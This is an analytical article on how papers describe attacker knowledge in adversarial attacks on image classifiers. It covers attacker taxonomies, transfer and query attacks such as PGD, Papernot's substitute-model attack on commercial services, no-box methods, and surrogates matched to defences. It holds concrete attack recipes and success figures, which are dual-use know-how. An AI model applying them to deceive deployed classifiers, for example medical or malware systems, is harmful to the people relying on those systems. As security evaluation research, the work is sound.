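Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort the attacker's information into four categories, model, data, training and defence, each with several levels. Model information may be the parameters, the exact architecture, a set of possible architectures, the scores the target returns, or only the labels it returns. Data may be the target's training set, other samples from the same distribution, or unrelated samples. Training information may be the full training procedure or a single fact about it, such as the loss function. Defence information may be the defence and its settings, the defence without its settings, or only a list of candidate defences.

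They describe each piece of information as an oracle, a term from cryptography for an imaginary device that answers one kind of question. For instance, an attacker with the score oracle can submit an image and receive the target's scores, possibly with a limit on the number of queries.

This lets them define what it means for one attacker to know more than another. One oracle dominates a second if an attacker who has only the first can work out, in a reasonable time, everything the second would reveal. Scores dominate labels, because the label is the category with the highest score. Labels do not dominate scores, because two models may give the same label to every image but give one of them different scores, and an attacker who sees only labels could never tell these models apart.

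Some pairs have no such relation. The exact architecture doesn't reveal which label the target will give an image, because that also depends on the parameters, and the labels don't reveal the exact architecture. So an attacker with only the architecture and an attacker with only label queries can't be ranked by how much they know. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order.

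The same reasoning works for complete attackers if the reader compares them one category at a time. An attacker who has downloaded the target's weights but has no data is not comparable with one who has the training set but no weights, so a paper can't claim that either attack works "with less knowledge". That claim is sound only if one attacker knows no more than the other in any category and less in at least one.

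The order compares only what information attackers have, not how much it helps them, and it sometimes gives odd results. Fenaux and Kerschbaum define same-distribution data as samples that are not in the training set. Neither kind of data can be worked out from the other, so the order doesn't rank an attacker with the exact training set above one with fresh samples from the same source. Most people would consider the exact training set harder to get.

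Their scheme draws attention to the training procedure, which the other two cover only briefly or not at all. They gathered 83 papers, most from 2022 or later, and narrowed them down to 20. Most of the transfer attacks whose results they studied used the target's training procedure to produce surrogates, an assumption the papers left unstated.

But their survey tables are less precise than the framework behind them. The framework can record how many queries remain, whereas the tables contain only "scores" or "labels". The tables also give the source of the data but not the amount, and have no entry for secret features.

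### Combining the schemes

The gaps are easier to see side by side.

| Item | Suciu and colleagues | Suya and colleagues | Fenaux and Kerschbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features the attacker can read | Yes | No | No |
| Architecture and parameters | Yes, under "algorithms" | No | Yes |
| Training procedure | Yes, under "algorithms" | No | Yes, as its own category |
| Source of the data | Yes | Yes, but the training set and same-distribution data count alike | Yes |
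| Amount of data | Partly | Yes, as enough or not enough | No |
| Data behind a pretrained surrogate | No separate entry | Yes | Under data and training |
| Knowledge of the defence | Only as a constraint | No | Yes |
| Type of answer from the target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number of queries | Only as a constraint | No | In the framework, not in the survey tables |

Suya and colleagues would classify the attacker who trained a surrogate on X-rays from the hospital's own machines as having no queries, complete overlap and sufficient data. If the attacker instead used stolen copies of the exact X-rays that the hospital trained on, the attack would stay in the same cell, but its description would change in both FAIL and Fenaux and Kerschbaum's scheme. If the attacker kept the first set of X-rays but sent the hospital's system a thousand queries before the attack, Suya and colleagues would move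 the attack to another column, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum would add scores or labels to the model information. All four FAIL dimensions would stay the same.

A practical list therefore has a line for each row of the table, marked "used", "not used" or "not stated". A reader can usually decide between the first two by asking whether the attack could still run without the item. PGD on a downloaded model, for example, can run without the training set, so the training set is "not used". An item should stay "not stated" until the code, an appendix or the authors supply the answer.

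### The five attacks in the PGD paper

Mądry and colleagues described their attacks unusually clearly, so their paper is a good one to practise on. They trained networks to resist PGD by using its adversarial examples as training data, a defence called adversarial training. They then tested these networks with five kinds of attack, two of which they called white-box and three black-box. Fenaux and Kerschbaum use the paper as the worked example of their framework, but several of their entries don't fit the procedure they describe.

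| Attack | Fenaux and Kerschbaum's entry | What the attack uses |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the target itself | Parameters; loss function; no defence knowledge | Parameters and a loss function |
| PGD on the target with a different loss | Parameters; full knowledge of the defence | Parameters |
| Transfer from an independently trained copy | Scores and architecture; training data; training procedure; full knowledge of the defence | The same, without the scores |
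| Transfer from a copy trained on ordinary images | Scores and architecture; training data; training procedure; no defence knowledge | Architecture, training data, and the training procedure without the defence |
| Transfer from a different architecture | Possible architectures; training data; training procedure; full knowledge of the defence | A network with another architecture; the list of attacks doesn't describe its training |

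Fenaux and Kerschbaum contradict themselves about PGD on the target itself. Their table lists no defence knowledge for this attack, but in the text they give the attacker an oracle for full awareness of the defence. They also give the attacker that oracle in their pseudocode, but never use it there.

The empty cell describes the attack more accurately. Adversarial training changes the parameters and adds nothing that runs when the network classifies an image, so an attacker who holds the parameters already has everything the defence produced. One could also argue that such an attacker is fully aware of the defence, but then the entry should be the same for the attack with a different loss, since both attack the same network with the same access. That attack replaces the training loss with the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect labels, which is a good reason to leave its training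 cell empty but not to give it a different entry under defence.

The transfer from an independently trained copy is the most revealing case. The attacker trains the copy with the target's architecture, data and procedure, including adversarial training, but starts from different random values. The attacker never needs the target's scores. The researchers look at the target's answers afterwards, but only to measure whether the attack worked.

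Fenaux and Kerschbaum may have taken the score access from a remark elsewhere in the PGD paper. Mądry and colleagues write that one can view transfer attacks as "zero order" attacks, in which the attacker can evaluate the target on chosen inputs but gets no gradients. That describes a query attack better than a transfer attack, and the attacks in their experiments don't rely on that access. Fenaux and Kerschbaum leave scores out of the entry for the attack that uses a different architecture, although it works by transfer too.

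For the copy trained on ordinary images, the row lists the original training procedure in one column and no knowledge of the defence in the next. These entries are inconsistent because adversarial training is both part of the training procedure and a defence. Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe the target's training procedure as including adversarial training, so an attacker who used that exact procedure would get a network with the defence, but this attacker's copy has none. The correct entry for the training procedure is partial information.

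The entry for the different architecture overstates the attacker's knowledge. In the framework, "possible architectures" means a set that includes the right one, and an attacker who picks another architecture doesn't need such a set. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also credit this attacker with the original training procedure and full knowledge of the defence, but Mądry and colleagues identify the network only by its architecture in their list of attacks.

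These corrections matter because the three black-box attacks gave very different results. On CIFAR-10, the defended network classified 87.3% of the images correctly without an attack. Seven-step PGD on the independently trained copy with the defence reduced this to 64.2%, while the same attack on the copy without the defence reduced it only to 86.0%. Both results have the same label, and both attackers had the architecture and the training data, but the results differ by nearly 22 percentage points because only one attacker trained the copy with the defence.

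*A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) similarly reports that, in its black-box tests, the most effective adversarial examples usually came from models trained by the same method as the target but with a different random seed. The paper suggests that hiding the training method could be an important part of a defence. That advice makes sense only if a black-box attacker may otherwise know the method, which many readers wouldn't expect.

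More knowledge didn't always help the attacker. On MNIST, the target kept 95.7% accuracy against the strongest attack from the independently trained copy, and 95.4% against the strongest one from the different architecture. A list of what the attacker used makes clear which attackers the figures compare, but readers can't predict such results from it.

The list can also help correct an unfair comparison. The target's accuracy fell from 64% under black-box attack to 46% under white-box attack, but the white-box attack used 20 steps of PGD and the black-box attack used seven. With seven steps, the white-box attack left accuracy at 50.0%. About four points of the 18-point drop therefore come from the extra steps, and access to the parameters accounts for at most the other 14.

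Later papers used the label without all of these details. *RANDOM MASK* (2020) tests its own defence in what it calls Madry's black-box setting, which it describes as generating adversarial examples from naturally trained networks. That matches only the weaker of the two CIFAR-10 transfer attacks. Anyone comparing a newer defence's results in this setting with the PGD paper should use the figure of about 86%. Using the better-known 64% would make the newer defence look about 20 points better than it is.

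### A comparison with unequal knowledge

Differences in attacker knowledge also distort claims that one attack is better than another. The clearest example comes from Suya and colleagues, who reran a comparison of query attacks on targets that return all their scores. Researchers usually judge such attacks by success rate and average number of queries.

Square Attack makes random changes to an image and uses only the target model's answers to keep those that bring the model closer to a wrong answer. ODS-RGF, by Tashiro and colleagues, estimates the target's gradient from its answers, but uses the gradients of pretrained surrogate models to choose which directions to test. According to Suya and colleagues, the ODS-RGF paper used Square Attack as a baseline and claimed state-of-the-art results. The two attacks belong in different rows of Suya and colleagues' table because only ODS-RGF uses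 surrogates.

Suya and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same set-up and made four surrogates available to every attack. They also added a simple hybrid attack that builds adversarial examples on the surrogates and tries them on the target. It runs Square Attack on an image only if that image's adversarial example fails to transfer.

| Attack | Uses the surrogates? | Success rate | Average queries |
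|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid | Yes | 100% | 117 |

In the rerun, ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, which agrees with the original comparison of the two. But the hybrid needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and succeeded more often, even though it uses the surrogates in a much simpler way. ODS-RGF's advantage over Square Attack therefore doesn't show that it uses the surrogates well. Suya and colleagues note that the idea for the hybrid was published before ODS-RGF.

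The saving comes from images on which the transferred example worked at once, which by a rough estimate were about 95% of the total. This assumes that trying a transferred example takes one query and that Square Attack takes its usual 2,317 queries on each remaining image. An average of 117 queries then means that only 5% of the images needed the longer search. Images that resist transfer may be harder than usual and take more queries, in which case they made up less than 5%.

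By the same arithmetic, if the surrogates were useless and no image transferred, the hybrid would need 2,318 queries on average, one more than Square Attack. It would need fewer than ODS-RGF's 1,242 if at least about 46% of the images transferred. This assumes that ODS-RGF's average would stay the same with poor surrogates, although it would presumably rise. The hybrid's average of 117 therefore depends partly on how well these four surrogates matched the target, and it shouldn't be expected with other surrogates or targets.

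One rerun can refute a claim that an attack is the best available under given conditions by finding a better one, but it can't rank the attacks in general. Suya and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it covers only one set-up, with image classifiers, four surrogates and full scores. It doesn't test surrogates trained on unrelated data or a target that returns only labels. It also doesn't show that most published claims would fail in the same way, since the researchers chose this case to make a point.

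A reader can check a comparison without running new experiments by listing what the new attack and each competing attack used. If the new attack had something extra, the paper should include a baseline that uses the extra item in the most obvious way. For a surrogate model, that means first trying adversarial examples made on the surrogate against the target. Without that baseline, the reader can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the method and how much from the extra item.

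A comparison should also include attacks designed for settings where the attacker has less information. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to targets that return only the top label and its score, and tested it on targeted attacks. Their adaptation clearly beat the existing attack for this setting, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than the adaptation for most of the test. SignFlip is a legitimate baseline because an attacker who has the score can always ignore it.

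### Equal running time

Attackers with the same knowledge may still get different amounts of computation, as with the seven and twenty steps in the PGD paper. Most papers compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, usually 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues chose 40 for targeted attacks, following one of the few earlier papers to test them, and then let the attacks continue. The success rate of one attack, MIDI-FGSM, rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. It also overtook SMI-FGSM, which had been slightly ahead after equal numbers of steps. MIDI-FGSM's steps take about half as long, so it completes about twice as many in the same time.

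Running time alone made a difference of 60 points, which is larger than many differences that papers attribute to a better method or a better-informed attacker. Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success rate stops rising and comparing attacks by the time they take.

This advice raises a problem for an attacker who cannot query the target, because neither success nor loss on the surrogates shows when to stop. In the experiments, attacks reached 100% success on the surrogates almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising for much longer. Against one target with adversarial training, success was highest after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogates grew until the end. Researchers can find the best stopping point by checking the target after every step. If a paper reports the success rate at that point, it should list the target's answers among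 the information the attack used.

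## Check what the surrogate model was trained on

The surrogate's training data often conflict with a black-box label, because an outsider may have no way to get them. The data affect the attack by shaping the surrogate's gradient. In a one-step attack, the attacker uses the surrogate only to choose the direction of each pixel's change. If the surrogate's gradient had the same sign as the target's at every pixel, the attacker would produce the same image as a white-box attacker. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, measured how often the signs agree on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Near the centre of the image, where the digits are, surrogate and target agreed more often than two random patterns of signs, which would match at about half the pixels. Agreement grew as the surrogate's training went on, and it was lower for surrogates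 whose examples transferred less well.

Such agreement could also arise without shared data, because any network that classifies digits has to respond to the same strokes. To find out how much the shared data contribute, researchers have to change the training data.

### What a surrogate can share with its target

In the earlier example of a hospital whose network sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased, the attacker's surrogate could share five things with that network.

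| Shared item | In the hospital example | Signs of it in a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Same examples | The X-rays the hospital trained on | Surrogate and target have the same named training set |
| Same distribution | Other X-rays from the same machines and years | The surrogate uses another part of the same data set, often the test or validation images |
| Same label set | The categories "healthy" and "diseased" | Both networks have the same list of output classes |
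| Same training recipe | The hospital's loss function, training schedule and image preparation | One training script produces both networks |
| Public pretrained weights | A downloaded network that the hospital also started from | The authors name a model but no data set |

These items overlap. A surrogate trained on the same examples as the target also has the same data distribution and nearly always the same labels. Pretrained weights can give the surrogate the target's labels and training recipe as well as its data. The test images are easy to overlook, because authors can correctly write that the attacker has none of the target's training data even when the surrogate learns from images that the same people collected in the same way.

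### A surrogate trained on the target's answers

Earlier transfer attacks used either the target's internals or an independently collected training set from the same population. Papernot and colleagues considered both assumptions too generous, the second because many systems need tens of thousands of labelled examples. Their attacker has no large data set and doesn't know the target's architecture, parameters or training data. The attacker can only send the target inputs and read the labels that come back.

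The attacker starts with a few images, asks the target to label them, and trains a surrogate F on the answers. The surrogate then helps to create new inputs:

x_new = x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[O(x)])

O(x) is the label that the target gave to x. J_F(x)[O(x)] is the gradient of the surrogate's output for that label with respect to the pixels, and λ is a small step, usually 0.1. The attacker has the target label the new inputs, adds them to the old ones and retrains the surrogate. The collection doubles each time, so n starting images require n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. Surrogates trained on labelled random noise failed to learn the task, so the attacker needs at least a few realistic images to begin with.

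Papernot and colleagues tested this on three commercial services that train a model on data a customer uploads. They uploaded the MNIST training images to each service and attacked the resulting models, whose training they couldn't see or influence. All the attacks below used the one-step method with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Service | Starting images | Queries | Surrogate | Adversarial examples misclassified |
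|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 150 MNIST test images | 9,600 by the formula | Neural network | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 100 handmade digits | 6,400 | Neural network | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 100 MNIST test images | 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% |
| Google | 100 MNIST test images | 800 | Logistic regression | 88.94% |
| Amazon | 100 MNIST test images | 2,000 | Logistic regression | 95.83% |
| Google | 100 MNIST test images | 2,000 | Logistic regression | 97.72% |

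The runs with 2,000 queries used two refinements, one of which extended only a random sample of the inputs after the first few rounds. Without the refinements, the same six rounds took 6,400 queries.

The handmade digits are the most useful part of the experiment for checking a knowledge claim. The 150 test images were not in the target's training set, but they came from the same distribution. To see whether this helped, the researchers drew ten examples of each digit with a laptop trackpad and repeated the attack with those instead. The success rate fell by only 5.5 percentage points, even though the new surrogate started with fewer images and correctly classified only 67% of the remaining MNIST test images, compared with 81% for the other. They didn't repeat this check on Amazon and Google, so those two results still involve same-distribution data, although only 100 images.

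Other assumptions are easy to accept. The attacker knows that the task is to recognise ten digits and that the service expects small greyscale images. The main figures for Amazon and Google come from the better of two surrogates, a logistic regression. After 800 queries, the other surrogate, a neural network, reached only 87.44% on Amazon and 84.50% on Google. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, so the better surrogate happened to be the same type of model as the target. An attacker who hadn't read the documentation could have tried both surrogates or sent more queries, since both surrogates exceeded 92% on both services after 6,400 queries.

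MNIST is an easy case. The researchers also trained a target themselves for a data set of German traffic signs, which has larger colour images. Starting from 500 or 1,000 test images, they found that between 64% and 69% of the examples transferred at the same budget.

### How the restriction disappeared

Later transfer papers mostly kept the black-box label but again gave the attacker the target's training data. Four groups of researchers describe this as normal practice. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues attribute it to convenience, since researchers can download several pretrained models for one benchmark, such as ImageNet, and transfer attacks between them. These tests measure transfer between architectures, but every surrogate was trained on the target's data. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore think the published success rates probably overstate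 how often real attacks would succeed.

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) and *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) describe earlier transfer attacks in the same way. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) questions when an attacker would realistically know nothing about a model yet have its exact training set. It argues that companies often publish the types of model they use but rarely share their labelled data, so a real attacker probably knows more about the model than about the data. Researchers usually assume the reverse in their experiments. Suya and colleagues' survey fits these accounts, as it includes many attacks with complete overlap and no queries.

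Because of this change, a citation to Papernot and colleagues doesn't reliably show what an attacker had access to. Authors may cite them for the claim that black-box transfer works without training data, then run an experiment in which the surrogate is trained on all of it.

### Fewer shared images and classes

Richards and colleagues separately varied how many training images and how many classes the surrogate and target shared. They trained each network on half of the available images, using different halves for no image overlap and the same half for complete overlap. Keeping the amount of data equal avoids a common mistake, in which a surrogate with less overlap also has less training data and is therefore a worse network.

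They treated classes similarly. Each network learned 50 classes from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, and the two networks had between two and 50 classes in common. They gave both networks the same architecture, attacked the surrogate with up to 1,000 steps of PGD, and averaged five runs for each combination. They measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy on test images from the shared classes, so a fall from 80% to 45% would count as 35%.

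The table gives the correlation between success and each kind of overlap. A value near 1 means more overlap went with more success, and a negative value means more overlap went with less. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and Mini-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Data set | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
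| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Richards and colleagues conclude that overlap doesn't affect success in the way one would expect. This is too strong for shared images, because having the target's exact images usually helped. It helped a lot on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the two data sets with 100 classes, where shared images account for about two thirds of the variation in success (the squared correlation, which assumes a straight-line relationship). Only CIFAR-10 goes against expectation, and there the figure is under a fifth.

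The number of shared classes has a less predictable effect. On CIFAR-100, attacks did slightly better with fewer shared classes, and results varied more from run to run. Some of this variation may come from which classes were chosen, since a test on two shared classes depends heavily on which two they are. Richards and colleagues don't explain the negative correlation and regard it as an open problem.

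Their remedy is masked PGD, which hides a random selection of the surrogate's output classes while it computes the gradient, then averages the result over 100 selections. An ordinary attack might push every picture of a dog towards a similar breed, which fails if the target has no class for that breed. The masked attack can't depend on any single class. With this method, the number of shared classes hardly mattered on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and success rose steadily with the share of common images. An attacker could therefore test the worst case, with few shared classes and no shared images, and use the result as a rough lower bound on the attack's success, though this bound is an observed pattern and hasn't been proved. A check on the full ImageNet showed the same general trend, but it covered at most 100 shared classes and had only one run per combination.

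They also repeated the Mini-ImageNet experiment with adversarial training for both networks. The training lowered the target's accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 points, and the loss was larger when the two networks shared fewer classes. This suggests that a defence tested only against surrogates with the target's label set may do worse against surrogates with different labels.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbation budget of 0.3 is far too large for most photographs, so the absolute success rates don't apply to ordinary attacks. A more important limitation is that both halves of the data always came from the same collection, so the attacker had same-distribution data even with no shared images. The experiment measures what the exact training images add to same-distribution data, but it can't show what happens when the attacker has only data from elsewhere.

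### No shared labels

Inkawhich and colleagues went further and gave the surrogate and target no labels in common. An attacker who wants the target to output "spider" can't push an image towards that class on a surrogate that lacks it, so their targeted attacks use one of the surrogate's classes as a proxy. To choose the proxy, the attacker sends images from the surrogate's classes to the target and records its predictions. If the target often classifies beetles as spiders, the attacker pushes the image towards "beetle" on the surrogate, hoping that the target will classify it as a spider.

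For the main experiments, they built 30 broad classes from ImageNet, such as birds or big cats, and split them into two groups of 15. They trained the surrogates on one group and the targets on the other. In the easier split, both groups contained some dogs, cats and vehicles, though of different kinds. In the harder split, the surrogates' group contained all the dogs, and the targets' group contained all the cats and vehicles. They tested six target architectures, allowed changes of up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, and used only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

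Each pair in the table shows the class that the attacker wanted and the proxy on the surrogate.

| Test | Wanted class and proxy | Any wrong answer | The wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier division | Large vehicle, small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Easier division | Large vehicle, boat | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| Harder division | Large vehicle, train | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Harder division | Clothing, instrument | 43.8% | 8.2% |
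| ImageNet to Places365 | Shoe shop, shoe shop | 94.8% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet to Places365 | Campsite, mountain tent | 88.9% | 59.5% |

These results are for an attack that changes the features inside the surrogate. An attack on the surrogate's final output did much worse. For the first pair, it produced a wrong answer 26.3% of the time and the answer the attacker wanted 6.2% of the time. The attack method therefore matters a great deal when the training data differ, and a weak result may be due to the method as easily as to the missing data.

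The last two rows are the more realistic test because the surrogate's data come from another source. Places365 contains photographs of scenes and shares only about ten classes with ImageNet. All 20 pairs produced wrong answers at least 75% of the time, a higher rate than in most of the other tests, even though the data have less in common. The weaker attack also caused about twice as many errors here, which suggests that the Places365 networks were easier to disturb, perhaps because they have to distinguish many similar scenes.

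The attacker still queries the target to find proxies. Inkawhich and colleagues describe these queries as few and note that the attacker sends them only once, but for Places365 they passed the whole ImageNet validation set, 50,000 images, through a target network. An attacker could send fewer images, or guess the obvious matches without any queries. The success rates also cover only the pairs that the researchers chose for having the closest correspondence. An attacker who has to produce one particular label may find no good proxy for it.

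### Two meanings of no-box

In Li and colleagues' no-box setting, the attacker can't query the target and has neither its training set nor a model pretrained on it. Li and colleagues class access to the target's training set, architecture or parameters as internal access. The attacker has at most 20 labelled images from two classes, including the image to be altered, and trains a new surrogate on them for each adversarial example.

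An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images memorises them and learns little that applies to other images. Li and colleagues instead used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They trained it on harder tasks than copying, such as turning a rotated picture upright or solving a four-piece jigsaw puzzle. The task that worked best used the labels. The attacker picks one image from each class as a prototype and trains the network to turn every image in the class into that prototype, which requires learning to tell the classes apart. The attack then changes an image so that the network's output moves away from the correct prototype and towards the other class.

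They tried this on Clarifai's celebrity recognition service. With ten face images per surrogate, the service's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40%, about as far as with examples built on ArcFace, a pretrained face-recognition model. This is good evidence that some attacks don't need a large data set. However, the attack takes a lot of computation, with up to 15,000 training steps and another 300 attack steps for each adversarial example. For faces on the open-source models, and in one of the two ImageNet settings, the perturbation budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 25 brightness levels, or two and a half times the budget of the BIA attack on ImageNet. The 20 ImageNet images came from the validation set, so the attacker had very little data, but it was still from the same distribution.

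Bose and colleagues use "NoBox" for a much better-equipped attacker. This attacker can't query the target but has a reference data set, with no limit on its size, that is similar to the target's training data, "e.g., sampled from the same distribution". The attacker also knows a class of models that includes the target. That class may be as broad as all networks of the DenseNet family, or it may contain only the target, in which case the attacker knows the target exactly. This definition of "no-box" therefore rules out little besides queries.

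Their attack is a game between two networks. A generator g alters images within the budget, and a classifier f learns to label the altered images correctly:

max over g, min over f of E[ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y)]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, z a random input that lets the generator vary its changes, ℓ the classifier's loss, and E the average over all images. Bose and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, at which the generator's examples are the most effective possible against whichever model in the class is hardest to fool. The proof assumes that averaging any two models in the class gives another model in the class. This isn't true of neural networks with a fixed architecture, so for them the theory is a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

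In practice, Bose and colleagues also train f to classify the unaltered reference images well, and they report that the most effective attacks require this. So their no-box attack depends on the kind of data that many readers would expect a no-box attacker to lack. Someone who finds the term "no-box" in a paper should check whether the attacker has such data.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and found success rates of 92.6% with the training data, 87.0% with other data from the same distribution and 47.2% with data from elsewhere. They conclude that an attacker who has neither the training data nor anything from the same distribution appears to do far worse. But the attacks differ in much more than their data, so the differences in success rate can't be attributed to the data alone.

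| Attack | Data | Model information | Targets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEG, variant B | Training data | Possible architectures | Five ordinary networks | 92.6% |
| AEG, variant A | Same distribution | Exact architecture | ResNet-18 only | 87.0% |
| BIA, variant A | Other data | Possible architectures | One custom network | 47.2% |

The last figure is the least reliable. It comes from an attack on a custom network that no other attack in the comparison was tested on, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat it as unreliable. The attack method also differs, so the 40-point drop could be due to the data, the target or the method. The Places365 experiment gives some reason to doubt that the data explain the whole drop. Its surrogate was trained on different data with mostly different labels and still caused error rates of at least 75%, though on different targets.

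Fenaux and Kerschbaum also mark the 87.0% as unreliable, since the AEG paper doesn't give the ordinary error rate of that ResNet-18. The comparison with 92.6% is uneven too, because 92.6% is an average over five architectures. On ResNet-18 alone, variant B reached 97.3%, which makes the gap 10 points instead of 6. Variant A also had the advantage of knowing the exact architecture, so the training data may have made a difference of more than 10 points.

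They list variant B as using the target's training data, but Bose and colleagues write that they don't assume access to the exact training set, so this entry needs checking before anyone relies on it. If the entry is right, the experiment gave the attacker more than the definition requires. Their tables are also inconsistent about SSAH, an ImageNet transfer attack that succeeded only 19.14% of the time. One table lists other data, and another lists the training data plus same-distribution data. The result could be evidence for or against the importance of data, depending on which table is correct.

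### The unstated training recipe

Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that papers on transfer attacks assume, without saying so, that the attacker knows the target's training procedure. Of the seven transfer attacks in their main comparison, five used the full procedure to produce surrogates. The other two, both variants of AEG, used the same loss function and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters) as the target.

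They are right that authors should disclose this. They also call the training procedure critical to success, but their comparison can't establish that because every transfer attack in it had at least part of the procedure. Papernot and colleagues had no access to MetaMind's training algorithm and still fooled its model with 84% of their examples, although they had queries and a large budget.

Papernot and colleagues also ran tests on a digit classifier that they trained themselves, which give a better idea of how much the surrogate's architecture matters. They built nine surrogates from the same 150 starting images and changed only the architecture. At a perturbation budget of 0.4, 75.7% of the adversarial examples from the surrogate with the target's own architecture transferred to the target. The rate was between 61% and 66% for five others that also used convolutional layers, which are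 standard in image models, and between 43% and 54% for three without them. The gap of about ten points between the matching surrogate and the best of the other convolutional ones is large enough to report, although Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of architecture as limited and the differences did shrink at larger budgets.

The surrogate's training procedure matters most when it includes a defence, as the PGD paper showed with its two copies. Choosing a surrogate to match a defended target raises separate questions.

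### When shared data are realistic

The best reply to these criticisms is that many targets are built from public data sets and public models, which an attacker may well have too. Richards and colleagues partly accept this. They tested partial overlap because developers commonly use public data, and they considered a shared architecture reasonable because so many developers reuse the same networks.

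Whether the reply succeeds depends on how the target was made. If a service runs a public model unchanged and the attacker can identify it, the attacker has the target's weights and doesn't need a surrogate. The attack is then white-box (weights only), and calling it black-box understates the attacker's knowledge. If the developer trained a new network on a public data set, a surrogate trained on the same set is realistic, as long as an outsider could find out which set it was. Model documentation often includes this information, and for common tasks there may be only a few candidates to try.

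A target fine-tuned from a public model is harder to judge. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on new data, usually with new labels. An attacker with the public model shares the target's starting weights and original training data, but not the private data or the final label set. Transfers between two ImageNet classifiers don't reproduce this situation, because the surrogate also shares the target's final task. Richards and colleagues don't cover it either, since they trained both networks from scratch every time. A paper that relies on this argument should include a target that its authors fine-tuned on data withheld from the surrogate.

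The reply fails for systems built on data that their owners guard. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that estimates patients' pain from their faces, which someone seeking drugs might want to deceive. Outsiders can't query the system, and since medicine has several ways of classifying pain, they probably don't know its categories. An attacker also can't copy a malware detector's label set with any confidence, because antivirus companies name and define malware families very differently and change those names and definitions as new families appear.

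A reviewer can ask the authors to name a real target for which the shared data would be available. If they can't, an additional experiment would help more than changing the label. The easiest is to train the surrogate and the target on different halves of the training set, as Richards and colleagues did. This shows how much the attack depends on having the exact images. To support a claim about outsiders with no access to the target's source of data, the authors need a surrogate trained on a different collection, such as ImageNet for a target that classifies scenes.

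## Check what the attacker knew about the defence

A defence is anything a developer adds to make a model harder to fool. Some defences, such as adversarial training, change how the model learns. Others alter each input before it reaches the model, or try to detect and reject adversarial examples. An attacker may know the model but not the defence, or the reverse, so readers can't tell from "white-box" or "black-box" alone whether the attacker knew about the defence.

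Suppose the hospital with the X-ray classifier starts to blur every image slightly before classifying it. A former employee may have a copy of the network, with all its parameters, but not know about the blurring. An outsider may have read about the blurring in a description of the system but have no access to the network. Most people would call the employee's attack white-box and the outsider's black-box, even though only the outsider can prepare for the blurring. NIST's general definition of white-box includes adaptive attacks, but many authors use the label for access to the parameters alone.

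Papers can misstate what the attacker knew about the defence in two opposite ways. A paper may call an attack black-box even though it was fitted to a particular defence, which raises the reported success rate and makes the attack look easier to carry out than it is. A paper may also report white-box robustness after testing an attacker who didn't know the defence was there, which raises the reported robustness and makes the defence look stronger than it is.

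### Surrogates that match the target's defence

A transfer attacker can use knowledge of the defence by choosing a different surrogate. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) measured how much this helps. They ran 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 test photographs and a budget of 4 out of 255 brightness levels. Nine were transfer attacks and four used queries, two of which also used surrogates. The abstract reports eight defences, but the main comparison covers nine defended networks.

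With ordinary surrogates, the attacks failed almost completely against defended targets. BASES, which uses queries to decide how much weight to give each of ten surrogates, succeeded 81.08% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 2.83% of the time against an adversarially trained one. Djilani and colleagues then repeated the attacks with adversarially trained surrogates. Swin-L, in the table, is one of the most strongly defended networks they tested.

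| Attack | Target | Ordinary surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Undefended ResNet-50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| GHOST | Defended Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| BASES | Undefended ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| BASES | Defended Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Across all the attacks, the adversarially trained surrogates raised success against defended targets by an average of 6.42 points (6.49 in the paper's introduction) and lowered it against the undefended one by 35.19 points. The likely reason is gradient similarity, which also explains transfer in general. On 1,000 images, the gradients of defended targets were closer in direction to those of defended surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different.

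The attacker needs to know whether the target is defended, because the surrogate that works better against a defended target works worse against an undefended one. Suppose that someone using GHOST has a single attempt. The adversarially trained surrogate gains them 7.63 points if the target has a defence like Swin-L's and loses them 31.41 points if it has none, so it is the better choice only if they are more than about 80% sure that the target is defended. This threshold is rough because the two targets also differ in architecture, but an attacker would still need a good reason to expect a defence before choosing such a surrogate.

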